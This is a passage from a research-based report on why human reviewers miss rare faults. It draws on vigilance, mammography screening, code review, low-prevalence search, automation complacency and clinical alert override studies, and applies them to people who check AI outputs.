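Earlier experiments with symbols had variously found that detection fell, improved or changed little over time. In 1984 Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when the signal was any pair that differed by no more than 1, but improved when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Warm's team attributed the improvement to growing motivation. Loeb and colleagues failed to reproduce the improvement in 1987. Since then, some researchers have reported little or no change with symbols, and others have reported a full decrement. The meta-analysis by See and colleagues included too few studies of most kinds of symbolic task to settle the matter.

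Gyles and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to the way researchers analysed the data. Signal detection theory assumes that errors come from noisy evidence, but anyone who looks properly can tell whether 6 and 7 differ by more than 1. Misses in such a task are mostly guesses, slips or lapses, which the formula for d′ turns into an apparent loss of sensitivity. Much factual checking is similar. A reviewer either compares a quoted price with a price list or skips the comparison, and a lower d′ would misrepresent skipping as reduced sensitivity.

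Some other tasks used letters or digits but mainly tested perception. Mouloua and Parasuraman asked people to spot lowercase letters in a stream of capitals. Detection declined more when other letters surrounded the target or when the target could appear away from the centre of vision. Matthews and colleagues covered their digits with visual noise. People in these experiments may have missed signals because they could not see them well. If so, the results belong with those for dim lights.

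The rarity of signals may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In Claypoole and colleagues (2019), signals made up no more than 2% of items, and the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. In several of Warm's tasks, signals made up 10% or less of items, and the hit rate fell by 10 points or more between the first and second 20 minutes. The server task, where 20% of items were signals, showed almost no drop. The experiments differ in other ways, but the pattern would fit Craig's idea that people start out expecting too many signals and gradually adjust. The server task's encouraging result may therefore not carry over to reviewers who see one fault in 1,000 items.

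### Breast screening in England and Norway

Mammogram readers in breast screening look for rare signals under conditions much closer to professional review. The images stay on the screen, and readers decide how long to look. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, puts the prevalence in North America at three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests, and other readers settle any disagreement.

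Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, used this double reading to test for a vigilance decrement. Normally both readers go through a batch in the same order, so if detection declines during the batch, both are at their weakest on the same women. If one reader works in reverse, the women one sees last are those the other sees first, so the pair should catch more cancers between them and disagree more often. Software randomly assigned 37,688 batches at 46 centres to be read in the same or opposite orders. The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers.

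Reversing the order made no difference. The programme detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and in 0.87% when they were the same, and disagreements were no more common with opposite orders. The median batch had only 35 women, but reading 40 cases takes 20 to 30 minutes, about as long as the steepest part of the decline lasted in Mackworth's experiments.

The reversed order might not have revealed a small decline, so the team also followed individual readers through a batch. The odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same at the 40th case as at the first (odds ratio 0.987, 95% confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048). The lower end of that interval is a loss of about 7%, somewhat less than the roughly 10% in Mackworth's first half-hour. The recall rate fell from 6.4% at the first case to 4.6% at the 40th, as readers sent fewer healthy women for unnecessary tests.

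The trial team could not yet count cancers that both readers had missed. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data with three years of follow-up, adding 2,046 women whose cancers were found through symptoms. They also joined consecutive batches into one run when a reader had not taken a break of at least 20 minutes between them. Runs reached 200 cases, which took most readers more than two hours. The team found no significant change in cancer detection or sensitivity, while recalls continued to fall and the average time per case dropped from 74 seconds to 55.

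Norwegian readers showed a similar fall in false alarms, but they also missed more cancers. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists and treated a 15-minute break as the end of a batch. The table shows modelled rates from both countries.

| Cases since the last break | Recall rate, England | Sensitivity, Norway | Specificity, Norway |
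|---|---|---|---|
| Start (England) or 10th case (Norway) | 4.66% | 88.6% | 94.8% |
| 40th case | 3.99% | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| 100th case | 3.69% | 86.9% | 95.5% |
| 200th case | 3.24% | 84.8% | 96.2% |

In medicine, sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader catches (the hit rate, not d′), and specificity is the share of healthy women the reader correctly clears. In Norway, modelled sensitivity had dropped to 82.4% by the 300th case.

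In the Norwegian study, Backmann and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if the other reader caught it, so their figures exclude cancers that both readers overlooked. They also suspect that staff sometimes told readers about worrying cases, which readers then examined first. The modelled rates therefore leave out the first three cases of each batch, but early cases might still differ from late ones. The English team could check this directly in its later analysis because its two readers examined the same women's cases in opposite orders. Both recalled fewer women as the batch went on.

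Still, the English and Norwegian results differ less than the studies' conclusions do. In England, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found an odds ratio for detecting cancer of 0.998 for every five additional cases, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, that compounds to about 8% lower odds, with an interval from about 21% lower to 3% higher. In Norway, the detection rate fell by 10%, from 4.0 per 1,000 women at the 10th case to 3.6 at the 200th. The English interval includes a decline as large as Norway's, though it also includes no decline.

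A stricter criterion alone could produce a loss of that size. A reader who at first recalls 80% of women with cancer and 4% of women without it has a d′ of about 2.6. If the criterion rises until the reader recalls only 2.5% of women without cancer, the standard equal-width curves predict that sensitivity will drop to about 74%, or 8% fewer cancers detected. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that the criterion rose and d′ did not change. However, they suggest that English readers recall women so readily at first that those they later stop recalling had only minimal signs of cancer, so the real loss may be smaller.

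They propose that readers also stop searching each image sooner as a session goes on. The Norwegian radiologists' median time per case fell from 35 seconds at the 10th case to 23 at the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimated that shorter reading times accounted for 17% of the decline in cancers detected.

Breaks partly reversed the change in criterion. English readers' recall rate started at about 5% after at least eight hours away, and at 4.7% when the analysis included all breaks of 20 minutes or more. They also slowed down again. After a break, readers therefore raised more false alarms without finding measurably more cancers, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers choose when to stop. Rules for similar jobs are much stricter. Guidance for cervical screening in England set a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European aviation rules limit continuous baggage screening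 to about 20 minutes.

These results cover a couple of hours, not a whole working day. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review of research on tired radiologists, describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of ten trainees on shifts of more than ten hours. The trainees' preliminary reports had major discrepancies with the final reports for 2% of images in the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. Hanna and colleagues analysed 2.9 million radiological examinations and also found more major discrepancies late in shifts, and in longer and busier shifts. A discrepancy can be a false finding as well as a miss, and people at the end of a long shift may simply be sleepy. An organisation that found no decline over its reviewers' first two hours would still have little reason to assume that there is none by the tenth hour.

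### Later files in a code review

In code review, programmers check a colleague's changes before these become part of a product. They read for meaning and can move around the code freely. Most tools list the changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change spread over five short files. They planted one defect in the first file and an unrelated one in the last, without telling the participants, and swapped the positions of the two files for about half of them.

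One defect was a condition that failed to cover a case described in the documentation. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people found it (61%), but only 18 of 50 did when it came last (36%). The other defect was a missing "break" statement, which makes a program run on into the next instruction. It was found by 26 of 50 people when its file came first (52%) and 24 of 56 when it came last (43%), a difference that could easily be chance. On average, the first file was visible for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most participants did not think a defect's position had affected whether they found it.

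The experiment measured missed defects directly, which makes it more useful than surveys of tired programmers. But it shows the effect of a file's position within a single short review, not of hours of work. The participants could have spent longer on the last file but chose not to. They may have become less attentive or decided they had done enough. Either would leave the end of a long AI-written document less well checked than the beginning.

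Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same effect in the history of 182 software projects. Across 330,343 sets of changes, they checked whether each file needed a bug fix the next time someone changed it. The share needing a fix rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in 30th. This is weak evidence that reviewers tire, because the statistical effect was very small and only a large set of changes can have a 30th file. Bug fixes are also a crude measure of missed defects. The team identified them from words such as "fix" or "fail" in programmers' notes, and more than half of the files at every position were counted as needing one. Sets of ten files also had a much lower rate (35%) than sets of two or three (over 60%), which tiredness cannot explain.

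Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers spread their comments more thinly over larger changes. With each additional file, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. But a file may have no comments because it is sound, or because a reviewer read it carefully and had nothing to add.

### Conditions that make a decline more likely

Control over the pace probably matters a great deal. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who looked for simulated weapons at work. Their detection showed little sign of declining over time when the workload was low or moderate, but it did decline when the workload was high, even though they controlled the timing. Reviewers with a long queue and a daily target may be in the same position, because their employer limits their time even though their software doesn't.

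A signal that stays in view is easier to catch after a brief lapse in attention than a blip on a radar screen. High stakes help less reliably, since the wartime aircrews had strong reasons to pay attention and their detection still fell. Rare signals do not always lead to a steep drop in detection within a session. Cancers are rarer than the signals in Claypoole's experiment, yet screening readers' detection fell far less. Experience may be the reason, since readers in England must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and already know how uncommon cancer is.

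How readily reviewers flag items at the start also affects how many real faults they miss when they become stricter about what to flag. In the English trial, only about one recalled woman in five had cancer, so readers could drop many recalls while missing few cancers. A reviewer who already flags only fairly obvious faults will miss more real faults for each false alarm they avoid by becoming stricter still.

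## How rare errors and a reliable source reduce checking

Readers in the English screening trial caught about the same share of cancers late in a session as early on, but they could still have missed many throughout because cancers are so rare. Errors are also rare in a good AI system's outputs, and knowing that the system is usually right gives reviewers another reason to look less carefully.

### Searching for things that are seldom there

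In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures with clutter and overlapping shapes like those in a luggage X-ray. Each picture stayed on the screen until the person answered, so nobody missed a tool because the picture had disappeared. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. False alarms were less common at the lower prevalence, which Wolfe's later review gives as 2%.

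Student volunteers face no real consequences for missing a picture of a hammer, so Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. They added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed a cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, which raised prevalence only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session of about three hours, where prevalence was 50%.

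The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

A clinic differs from a laboratory in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. That argument is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out interruptions or time pressure. The team could not run a cleaner test, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and nobody could ask them to read thousands of healthy cases in a laboratory. Wolfe suggests that rarity might account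 for perhaps half of all the cancers missed in screening, but 50 cancers at one hospital are limited evidence for so large an estimate.

Wolfe's group found similar effects in newly trained airport screeners and in cytologists, who examine cervical cells for signs of cancer. A much larger dataset comes from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, the game distinguishes the effect of one kind of target being rare from the effect of targets being rare overall. A reviewer who sees many clumsy AI summaries but almost no invented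 court cases might stay alert to clumsy writing and still miss an invented case.

### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

A person can look straight at a target and still miss it, or give up before reaching it. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that rarity affects both kinds of miss. In their model, the searcher examines one object after another and needs a certain amount of evidence, the criterion, to call any of them a target. A quitting threshold determines how long the searcher goes on before answering "absent". When prevalence varied, people's criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" changed, but their sensitivity (d′) and the time they took to find a target did not.

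The radiologists' results are consistent with both routes. Their laboratory results correspond to a d′ of about 1.8. If the only change in the clinic had been a stricter criterion, which lowered false alarms from 27% to 20%, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers, but they missed 30%. Something else may well have added to the misses, though the false-alarm rates are based on 50 healthy cases and are too imprecise to exclude a change of criterion alone.

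*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that people look at fewer objects in each display as targets become rarer, which supports the idea of a shorter search. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) had 141 students look for a T among 24 similar shapes. Accuracy, measured as hits minus false alarms, averaged 0.56 when half the displays contained a T and 0.40 when a tenth did. When Ts were rare, students who spent longer on displays without one were much more accurate (a correlation of 0.79). However, Peltier and Becker list forcing people to respond more slowly among several interventions that had failed to raise detection in Wolfe's earlier experiments.

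They also gave each student a 15-minute test of sustained attention and scored the change in detection from the first quarter to the last. The correlation between this score and accuracy with rare targets was only 0.29, so a person whose detection stays steady over time is not necessarily good at finding rare targets.

*Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes the quitting-threshold explanation when it is applied to dynamic search, where the display changes as people look. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff proposed a simpler cause, that people get into the rhythm of pressing "absent" and press it before they can stop themselves. When they let people correct their last answer, the low prevalence effect disappeared. That finding would matter a good deal for anyone clicking "approve" all day, but Peltier and Becker point out that other teams,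 including their own, have not reproduced it.

### How strict a reviewer ought to be

Becoming stricter when faults are rare is often the right thing to do. Take a reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost of errors, and let r be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. For an item whose evidence lies a distance c above the midpoint between the two distributions, that evidence is e^(c·d′) times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one. At prevalence p, the odds that the item is faulty are therefore e^(c·d′) × p/(1 − p). Flagging is worthwhile when these odds exceed 1/r. Setting the two equal and solving for c gives the best criterion:

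c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/(p·r)].

The table applies this to the reviewer in the earlier example, whose d′ is 2.49.

| Prevalence | Misses, equal costs | False alarms, equal costs | Misses, r = 100 | False alarms, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 11% | 0.1% | 73% |
| 10% | 36% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 39% |
| 1% | 73% | 0.1% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 94% | under 0.01% | 37% | 1.5% |

With one fault in 1,000 items, this reviewer should let 37% of faults through even if a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. Flagging more readily would catch more faults, but the extra false alarms would do more harm than catching those faults would prevent. An organisation that finds this miss rate unacceptable needs reviewers who can tell good outputs from bad ones more reliably. Telling the present reviewers to be stricter would make things worse by the organisation's own weighting of misses and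 false alarms.

Reviewers go wrong when they misjudge how much harm each kind of mistake does. Evans and colleagues think that in ordinary life people do well to doubt that they have seen something rare, since somebody who seems to see a flying saucer is nearly always mistaken. But in cancer screening a miss does far more harm than a needless second look, and screeners may not adjust their everyday habit enough.

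### Feedback strengthens the effect

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity was 0.13 lower, but the interval included zero (−0.11 to 0.37). The criterion shift was about 0.05 standard deviations larger for each additional percentage point of difference in prevalence. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

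These are large effects by the standards of psychology, but they are measured relative to how much scores vary among people, so 1.80 can't be converted into a number of missed targets. That figure may also be too high, because smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which can happen when journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a more likely explanation. They could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the rest lacked the necessary data. They expect future studies to find a shift in the same direction, since their 95% prediction interval runs from 0.10 to 3.50.

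When experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, the shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger than when they gave no feedback (interval 0.08 to 1.86). Caruso and colleagues ran 24 such regressions, so about one would come out significant by chance alone, and this interval only just excludes zero. But they had set out to test the effect of feedback, and separate experiments agree with their result. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and experts to tell cancerous blood cells from normal ones. According to Caruso and colleagues' summary, both groups became stricter at low prevalence when they had feedback, and neither shifted significantly without it.

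This seems to conflict with Mackworth's clock test, where feedback prevented a decline. But Mackworth's subjects received feedback only after signals, which reminded them that signals were occurring and that they had missed some. In a search experiment, feedback follows every trial, and when targets are rare, nearly all of it confirms that "absent" was correct, so people learn how rarely a target appears. In the meta-analysis, a summary at the end of each block had no reliable effect on the criterion, but those data came from a single publication.

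Reviewers of AI outputs seldom learn whether each judgment was right. Caruso and colleagues suspect that laboratory studies with constant feedback exaggerate the effect for such work. But the effect may still be large without that feedback. The radiologists in the clinic also learned the truth about few of their decisions, and they missed more than twice as many cancers there as in the laboratory.

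### Mind wandering

Searching many displays without finding a target is boring, and bored people think about other things. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explains why people miss rare targets. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10% of displays for 27 people and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else. They received no feedback on accuracy, because people who knew they had made a mistake might have blamed it on mind wandering.

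People missed more targets when they reported mind wandering, and the increase was greater in the rare-target group. The team then compared statistical models of the displays that contained a T. The best-fitting model predicted misses from mind wandering and left out prevalence. Bayes factors favoured it by between eight and ten to one over the models that included both. On a second measure, how well each model would predict new data, these models performed almost equally well.

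Dewis and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion than their title suggests. They think rarity works partly through mind wandering and partly directly, because mind wandering alone would be hard to reconcile with two decades of other research. They add that asking people about their thoughts so often probably brought them back to the task, so the experiment may understate the problem.

The rare-target group reported clearly more mind wandering than the other group only on displays with a T. On the rest, the difference was small and could have been chance. This doesn't fit well with the idea that mind wandering caused the misses. People can't know before a display appears whether it contains a T, so boredom should cause as much mind wandering on displays with a T as on those without. Finding a rare T may have made people more alert, so that they answered "thinking about the search", while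 those who missed it stayed less alert. In that case, some of the misses would be causing the reports of mind wandering. The two estimates are uncertain enough that this pattern may be chance.

If mind wandering causes many of the misses, those misses are lapses rather than the result of a stricter criterion. Mind wandering also seems to differ from giving up early, because people who reported it took slightly longer to dismiss a display without a T.

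### When rare faults make reviewers less strict

Rarity can also lower the criterion. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots that ranged from very purple to very blue and asked which were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, people began to judge neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and innocuous requests as unethical when unethical requests became rare. Neither warning people in advance nor paying them to resist stopped the shift. The researchers named this effect prevalence-induced concept change.

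Feedback seems to determine whether rare targets make people more reluctant to say "yes", as in the findings above, or less reluctant, as here. Caruso and colleagues describe later experiments by Lyu and others in which people sorted items along a continuous scale. As members of a category became rare, people widened the category if they got no feedback and narrowed it if they did. The widening may happen because people who keep answering "no" and never hear whether they are right begin to doubt their idea of what a "yes" looks like.

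The widening also depends on the kind of judgement. It is clearest when people judge single items along a continuous scale with no obvious boundary, and it was weak when people classified skin lesions. In visual search, withholding feedback has usually only removed the shift towards a stricter criterion, without reliably producing a shift towards a looser one.

Reviewers of AI outputs are therefore most likely to show concept change when they judge faults of degree, such as a rude tone or a biased description, and nobody confirms or corrects their decisions. If a company improves its chatbot until openly rude replies almost disappear, its reviewers may start flagging replies that are merely curt. They would catch more borderline cases and raise more false alarms, and the share of replies they flag might hardly change. A manager who judged the chatbot by that share would then conclude that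 the improvements had failed. There is little reason to expect the same with a wrong drug dose or a misquoted price, because what counts as an error does not depend on what the reviewer has seen recently.

### Automation that seldom fails

If an AI system is right 99% of the time, the prevalence of faults in its output is 1%, so a more reliable system has rarer faults. Unlike people searching pictures in a laboratory, people who monitor a machine form an opinion of it and usually have other things to do. They can leave the machine alone while they do them, whereas searchers must answer every trial.

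Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants in a simplified flight simulator kept a marker on target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the automation failed to correct one, the participant had to notice and step in. The automation's reliability stayed constant at either 87.5% or 56.25% for some participants, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

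People caught about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82% when it varied. The average reliability in the variable condition lay between the two constant levels, so average reliability alone can't explain the difference. Constant reliability seems to have led people to stop looking, perhaps because nothing made them revise their first opinion of the automation. In a second experiment, the gauges were the only task, and people monitored them well even when reliability was constant, so participants in the first experiment evidently could see the failures but missed them because their attention was on the other tasks.

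The group with 87.5% reliability faced two failures every ten minutes, so it got many more reminders that the automation could fail than most reviewers of a mature AI system do. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested conditions closer to those reviewers' situation. The automation failed only once, either early or late in a 30-minute session. Many of the people who were also handling other flight tasks missed the failure, and more of them missed it when it came late. With only one observation per participant, the experiment can't distinguish a stricter criterion for reporting failures from a lapse in attention. It does combine three conditions that an experienced reviewer may face together: a source with a clean record, some time on the task and other work to do.

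Many AI products also appear constantly reliable to their users. If a coding agent handles routine requests well for weeks, its user has no reason to check its work more closely when it works on an unfamiliar system, even though it may be most likely to make mistakes then.

### When checking less is reasonable

Low detection in these experiments does not prove that anyone did anything wrong. Neville Moray argued in 2003 that researchers should call people complacent only if they check a system less often than an ideal monitor would. An ideal monitor with several things to watch rarely checks the dependable ones, and so will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one of them fails. Wolfe makes a similar point about foraging. A good berry picker leaves some fruit on each bush because the next bush will yield more for the same effort.

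The comparison can be written down. Checking an output costs k in time and effort. The output is faulty with probability p, the check catches a fault with probability H, and a fault that gets through causes a loss L. The check is worth making if

p × H × L > k.

Suppose a check takes two minutes of a reviewer's time, worth $1, and catches 80% of faults, each of which would cost $500. If 1% of outputs are faulty, the average check saves $4. If the AI improves until only 0.1% are faulty, the average check saves 40 cents but still costs $1, so it makes sense to stop checking, except for outputs where a fault would cost more than $1,250.

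Checking below this level is complacency. A reviewer may fall below it when the stakes rise but their habits don't change, as when a programmer approves a command on a live database as quickly as one on a test copy. They may also overestimate how reliable the AI is. Someone who checks half the outputs and catches 80% of the faults in them will find 0.4 faults per 100 outputs when there is actually one. Because the missed faults look like correct work, the AI's fault rate seems to be less than half its true value. If the reviewer then checks less, they find still fewer faults, and the AI seems even more reliable. Complaints from people who use the outputs can interrupt this cycle, but some faults never produce a complaint.

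A third possibility is that reviewers check as much as is worthwhile for them, but too little for everyone else, because they do all the work of checking and often bear little of the loss from a fault.

### Paying people to check

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, examined that conflict with a model in which an employer pays a person to check an AI's work. In the model, the pay needed to sustain checking rises as the AI's errors become rarer. A simplified version of the argument, which includes only the incentive to check, shows why.

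Assume the employer learns whether the result was good, but not whether the worker checked the output or approved it unread, so pay can depend on results but not on effort. Pay can't go below zero, so the employer can withhold a bonus but can't fine the worker. The worker knows the fault rate, p, and cares about expected pay minus the effort of checking, k. For simplicity, assume a check catches every fault.

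The employer offers a bonus B for each good result. A worker who checks always gets a good result and ends up with B − k. One who doesn't check still gets a good result whenever the AI was right, which has probability 1 − p, and so expects (1 − p)B for no effort. Checking is the better choice only if

B − k ≥ (1 − p)B, which simplifies to B ≥ k/p.

The fault rate is in the denominator because, as the AI improves, a good result becomes weaker evidence that the worker checked it. When the AI is nearly always right, a worker who checks nothing still collects nearly every bonus, so occasionally losing one is little incentive to check unless the bonus is large. The employer pays this bonus on every item, including the great majority that were sound from the start.

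If nobody checks, faults cost the employer an average of p × L per item, so paying k/p to prevent that loss is worthwhile only if L exceeds k/p². The table assumes that a check costs the worker $1 of effort.

| Fault rate | Bonus needed per item | Loss per fault above which the employer gains by paying it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $100 |
| 1% | $100 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

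At a fault rate of 1%, a check is worth the effort if a fault would cost more than $100. The employer in this example will pay for a check only if a fault would cost at least $10,000. When a fault would cost between $100 and $10,000, checking would do more good than harm, but nobody does it. A better AI widens this range, though it also reduces the number of faults.

No real employer pays $1,000 to have one document read, and the figure is that high largely because of the assumption that pay depends only on final results. If the employer could confirm each fault the worker caught and pay k/p for it, the worker would have the same reason to check, but the employer would pay on only a share p of the items, an average of k per item no matter how rare faults became. The worker might then go months between payments, which few people would accept as a wage. An employer who could observe the checking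 itself would not need the bonus.

The model also treats checking purely as a burden. A reviewer who takes pride in careful work has a lower k, and if k is zero, the bonus is zero at any fault rate. Many radiologists probably have a lower k than someone paid per item to approve chatbot replies.

Even a generous bonus would affect only whether a worker checks. In the model, a worker who checks finds the fault, but the searchers in Wolfe's experiments looked at every picture and still missed nearly a third of the rare targets. Levari's participants shifted their judgements even when they could earn money by keeping them steady.

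## Overridden alerts in clinical decision support

For more than twenty years, hospitals have recorded how people respond to a checker that is often wrong. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, software called clinical decision support compares the order with the patient's record and raises alerts about possible problems. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Doctors override most alerts, but a high override rate is a sign of fatigue only if doctors should have responded differently to the alerts.

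### From the order to the override

The rules behind the alerts often come from a commercial drug database. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes the allergy rules at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. The software checks each new order against the patient's allergy list. It raises an alert if the drug is on the list, if it belongs to the same class as a listed drug (codeine for someone with a recorded morphine allergy), or if the database groups it with a listed drug as likely to provoke the same reaction. The alert halts the order, and the doctor either agrees with it or overrides it and picks a reason from a menu.

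Other alerts take more steps. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, tracked every click on an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. When a doctor opened the patient's chart, the alert appeared with a drug order already ticked. The doctor could accept the order, postpone the alert to the next visit, or override it and give a reason. Clicking "accept" only moved the order into a basket, where the doctor still had to sign it. Doctors signed about a third of the orders in the basket.

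Some alerts are passive: a warning appears beside the order, and the doctor can ignore it without clicking anything. Researchers then have to infer an override from the order going ahead, and this inference can be badly wrong. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) examined 182 cases from a Seoul emergency department in which the computer log suggested that the doctor had heeded the alert. In at least 155 of them, the patient's record showed that the doctor had gone ahead, often by entering the same order again within 48 hours.

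### Where the 49% to 96% range comes from

Papers on alert fatigue often state that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. The range comes from *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and three colleagues that tabulated nine studies published between 2000 and 2004. Each figure is the rate for one kind of alert in one study. The 49% is the lowest override rate for alerts about definite drug allergies in a five-year study, during which the rate rose to 73%. The 96% is the override rate for medium-severity drug interaction alerts in primary care.

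The review's range excludes serious overdose alerts, which doctors overrode only 27% of the time, and rates of 35% and 43% from a study that had sorted its alerts unusually. Later papers tend to omit these exceptions. Ancker and colleagues give the range for alerts in general. Ye and Bronstein (2025), in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, credit it to a different team, Phansalkar and colleagues, and apply it only to drug interaction alerts.

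Recent rates are mostly near or above the top of the old range. At the Birmingham hospital, prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, and the override rate for all interruptive alerts there was 81.3%. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) reports rates consistently above 90% for drug interaction alerts, based on literature up to early 2024. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* similarly found a rate of 92% across 7,098 alerts at one hospital. Doctors overrode the blood pressure alert less often, 59.6% of the time, and postponed it another 14.6% of the time.

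The number of alerts varies widely, as does the response to them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes two Saudi hospitals where the software produced 323 alerts per 100 drugs ordered for inpatients and 38 per 100 for outpatients. Clinicians overrode 95% of all these alerts.

### An override is not a miss

A doctor who overrides a false alert has made a correct rejection, just like a programmer who approves an AI agent's harmless command.

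Van der Sijs and colleagues use a flow chart to show how a doctor may come to override an alert. The doctor may not read it, may misunderstand it, or may click the wrong button. An override is justified only when the doctor has read the alert and reasonably decided that the drug's benefits outweigh the risk, or that the patient's recorded allergy is out of date. Accepting an alert can also be a mistake, because it may deprive a patient of a drug they need or add one they don't. Samal and colleagues found four orders that doctors had apparently signed by accident from the blood pressure alert. One was discovered when a patient noticed a drug on their medication list that they had never taken.

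An alert can affect what a doctor does even if the doctor overrides it. In the trial of the blood pressure alert, doctors who saw it took the recommended kind of action for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% in a group whose alerts stayed hidden. Many of the doctors apparently closed the alert and ordered the drug later in the visit. The most common reasons they gave for overriding it were that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient.

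Researchers assess whether overrides were appropriate by having pharmacists and doctors review patients' records against criteria written for each type of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides. The share that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% overall, and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts alone. In two of the studies, which Nanji and colleagues conducted in a Boston health system, experts judged about half of outpatient overrides and about 60% of inpatient overrides appropriate.

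Those averages combine very different results for different types of alert. The next table covers one of Nanji's studies and two by Wong and colleagues, using figures from Poly and colleagues' review. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that experts judged inappropriate, which assumes that the overrides they examined were typical.

| Alert and setting | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Share of all alerts wrongly overridden |
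|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy, outpatients (Nanji, 2009–2011) | 77% | 92% | about 6% |
| Kidney function, outpatients (Nanji, 2009–2011) | 78% | 12% | about 69% |
| Kidney function, intensive care (Wong, 2009–2011) | 74% | 27% | about 54% |
| Kidney function, intensive care (Wong, 2016–2017) | 97% | 88% | about 12% |
| Drugs risky in old age, intensive care (Wong, 2016–2017) | 2% | 14% | about 2% |

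In Nanji's study, outpatient clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. Wong's two studies took place at the same hospital, before and after it replaced its own record system with a commercial one. The new system raised many kidney alerts about routine potassium and magnesium orders, which the old one had not flagged. The override rate for kidney alerts rose, but a much smaller share of those alerts were wrongly overridden. A manager who watched only the override rate would have concluded that doctors were paying less attention to patients' kidneys. The number of wrong overrides may still have risen, because the hospital's total number of alerts rose about fivefold.

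### How many valid alerts doctors dismiss

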